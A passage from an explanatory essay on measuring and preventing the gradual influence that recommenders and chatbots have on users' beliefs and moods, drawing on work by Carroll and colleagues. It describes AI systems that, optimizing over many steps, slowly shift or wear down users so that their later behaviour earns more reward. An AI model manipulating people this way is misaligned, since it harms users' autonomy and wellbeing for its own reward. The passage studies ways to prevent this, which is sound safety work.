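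Measuring accumulated influence requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's starting opinion is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. They describe attempts to estimate "natural shifts", meaning how people would have changed without the system. For the voters, this would require a similar group who hadn't used the chatbot, which is hard to find once nearly everyone uses one.

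A developer can also try to prevent influence from accumulating without measuring it. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender can't make anyone addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could gradually change people in ways that make their later behaviour earn it more reward. One remedy is to train the system as if its outputs had no effect on the parts of a user that it shouldn't change, such as her moods or beliefs. A health assistant trained this way would earn no reward for wearing its user down over several months, but it would also earn none for slowly changing how she feels about vegetables, which she may want it to do.
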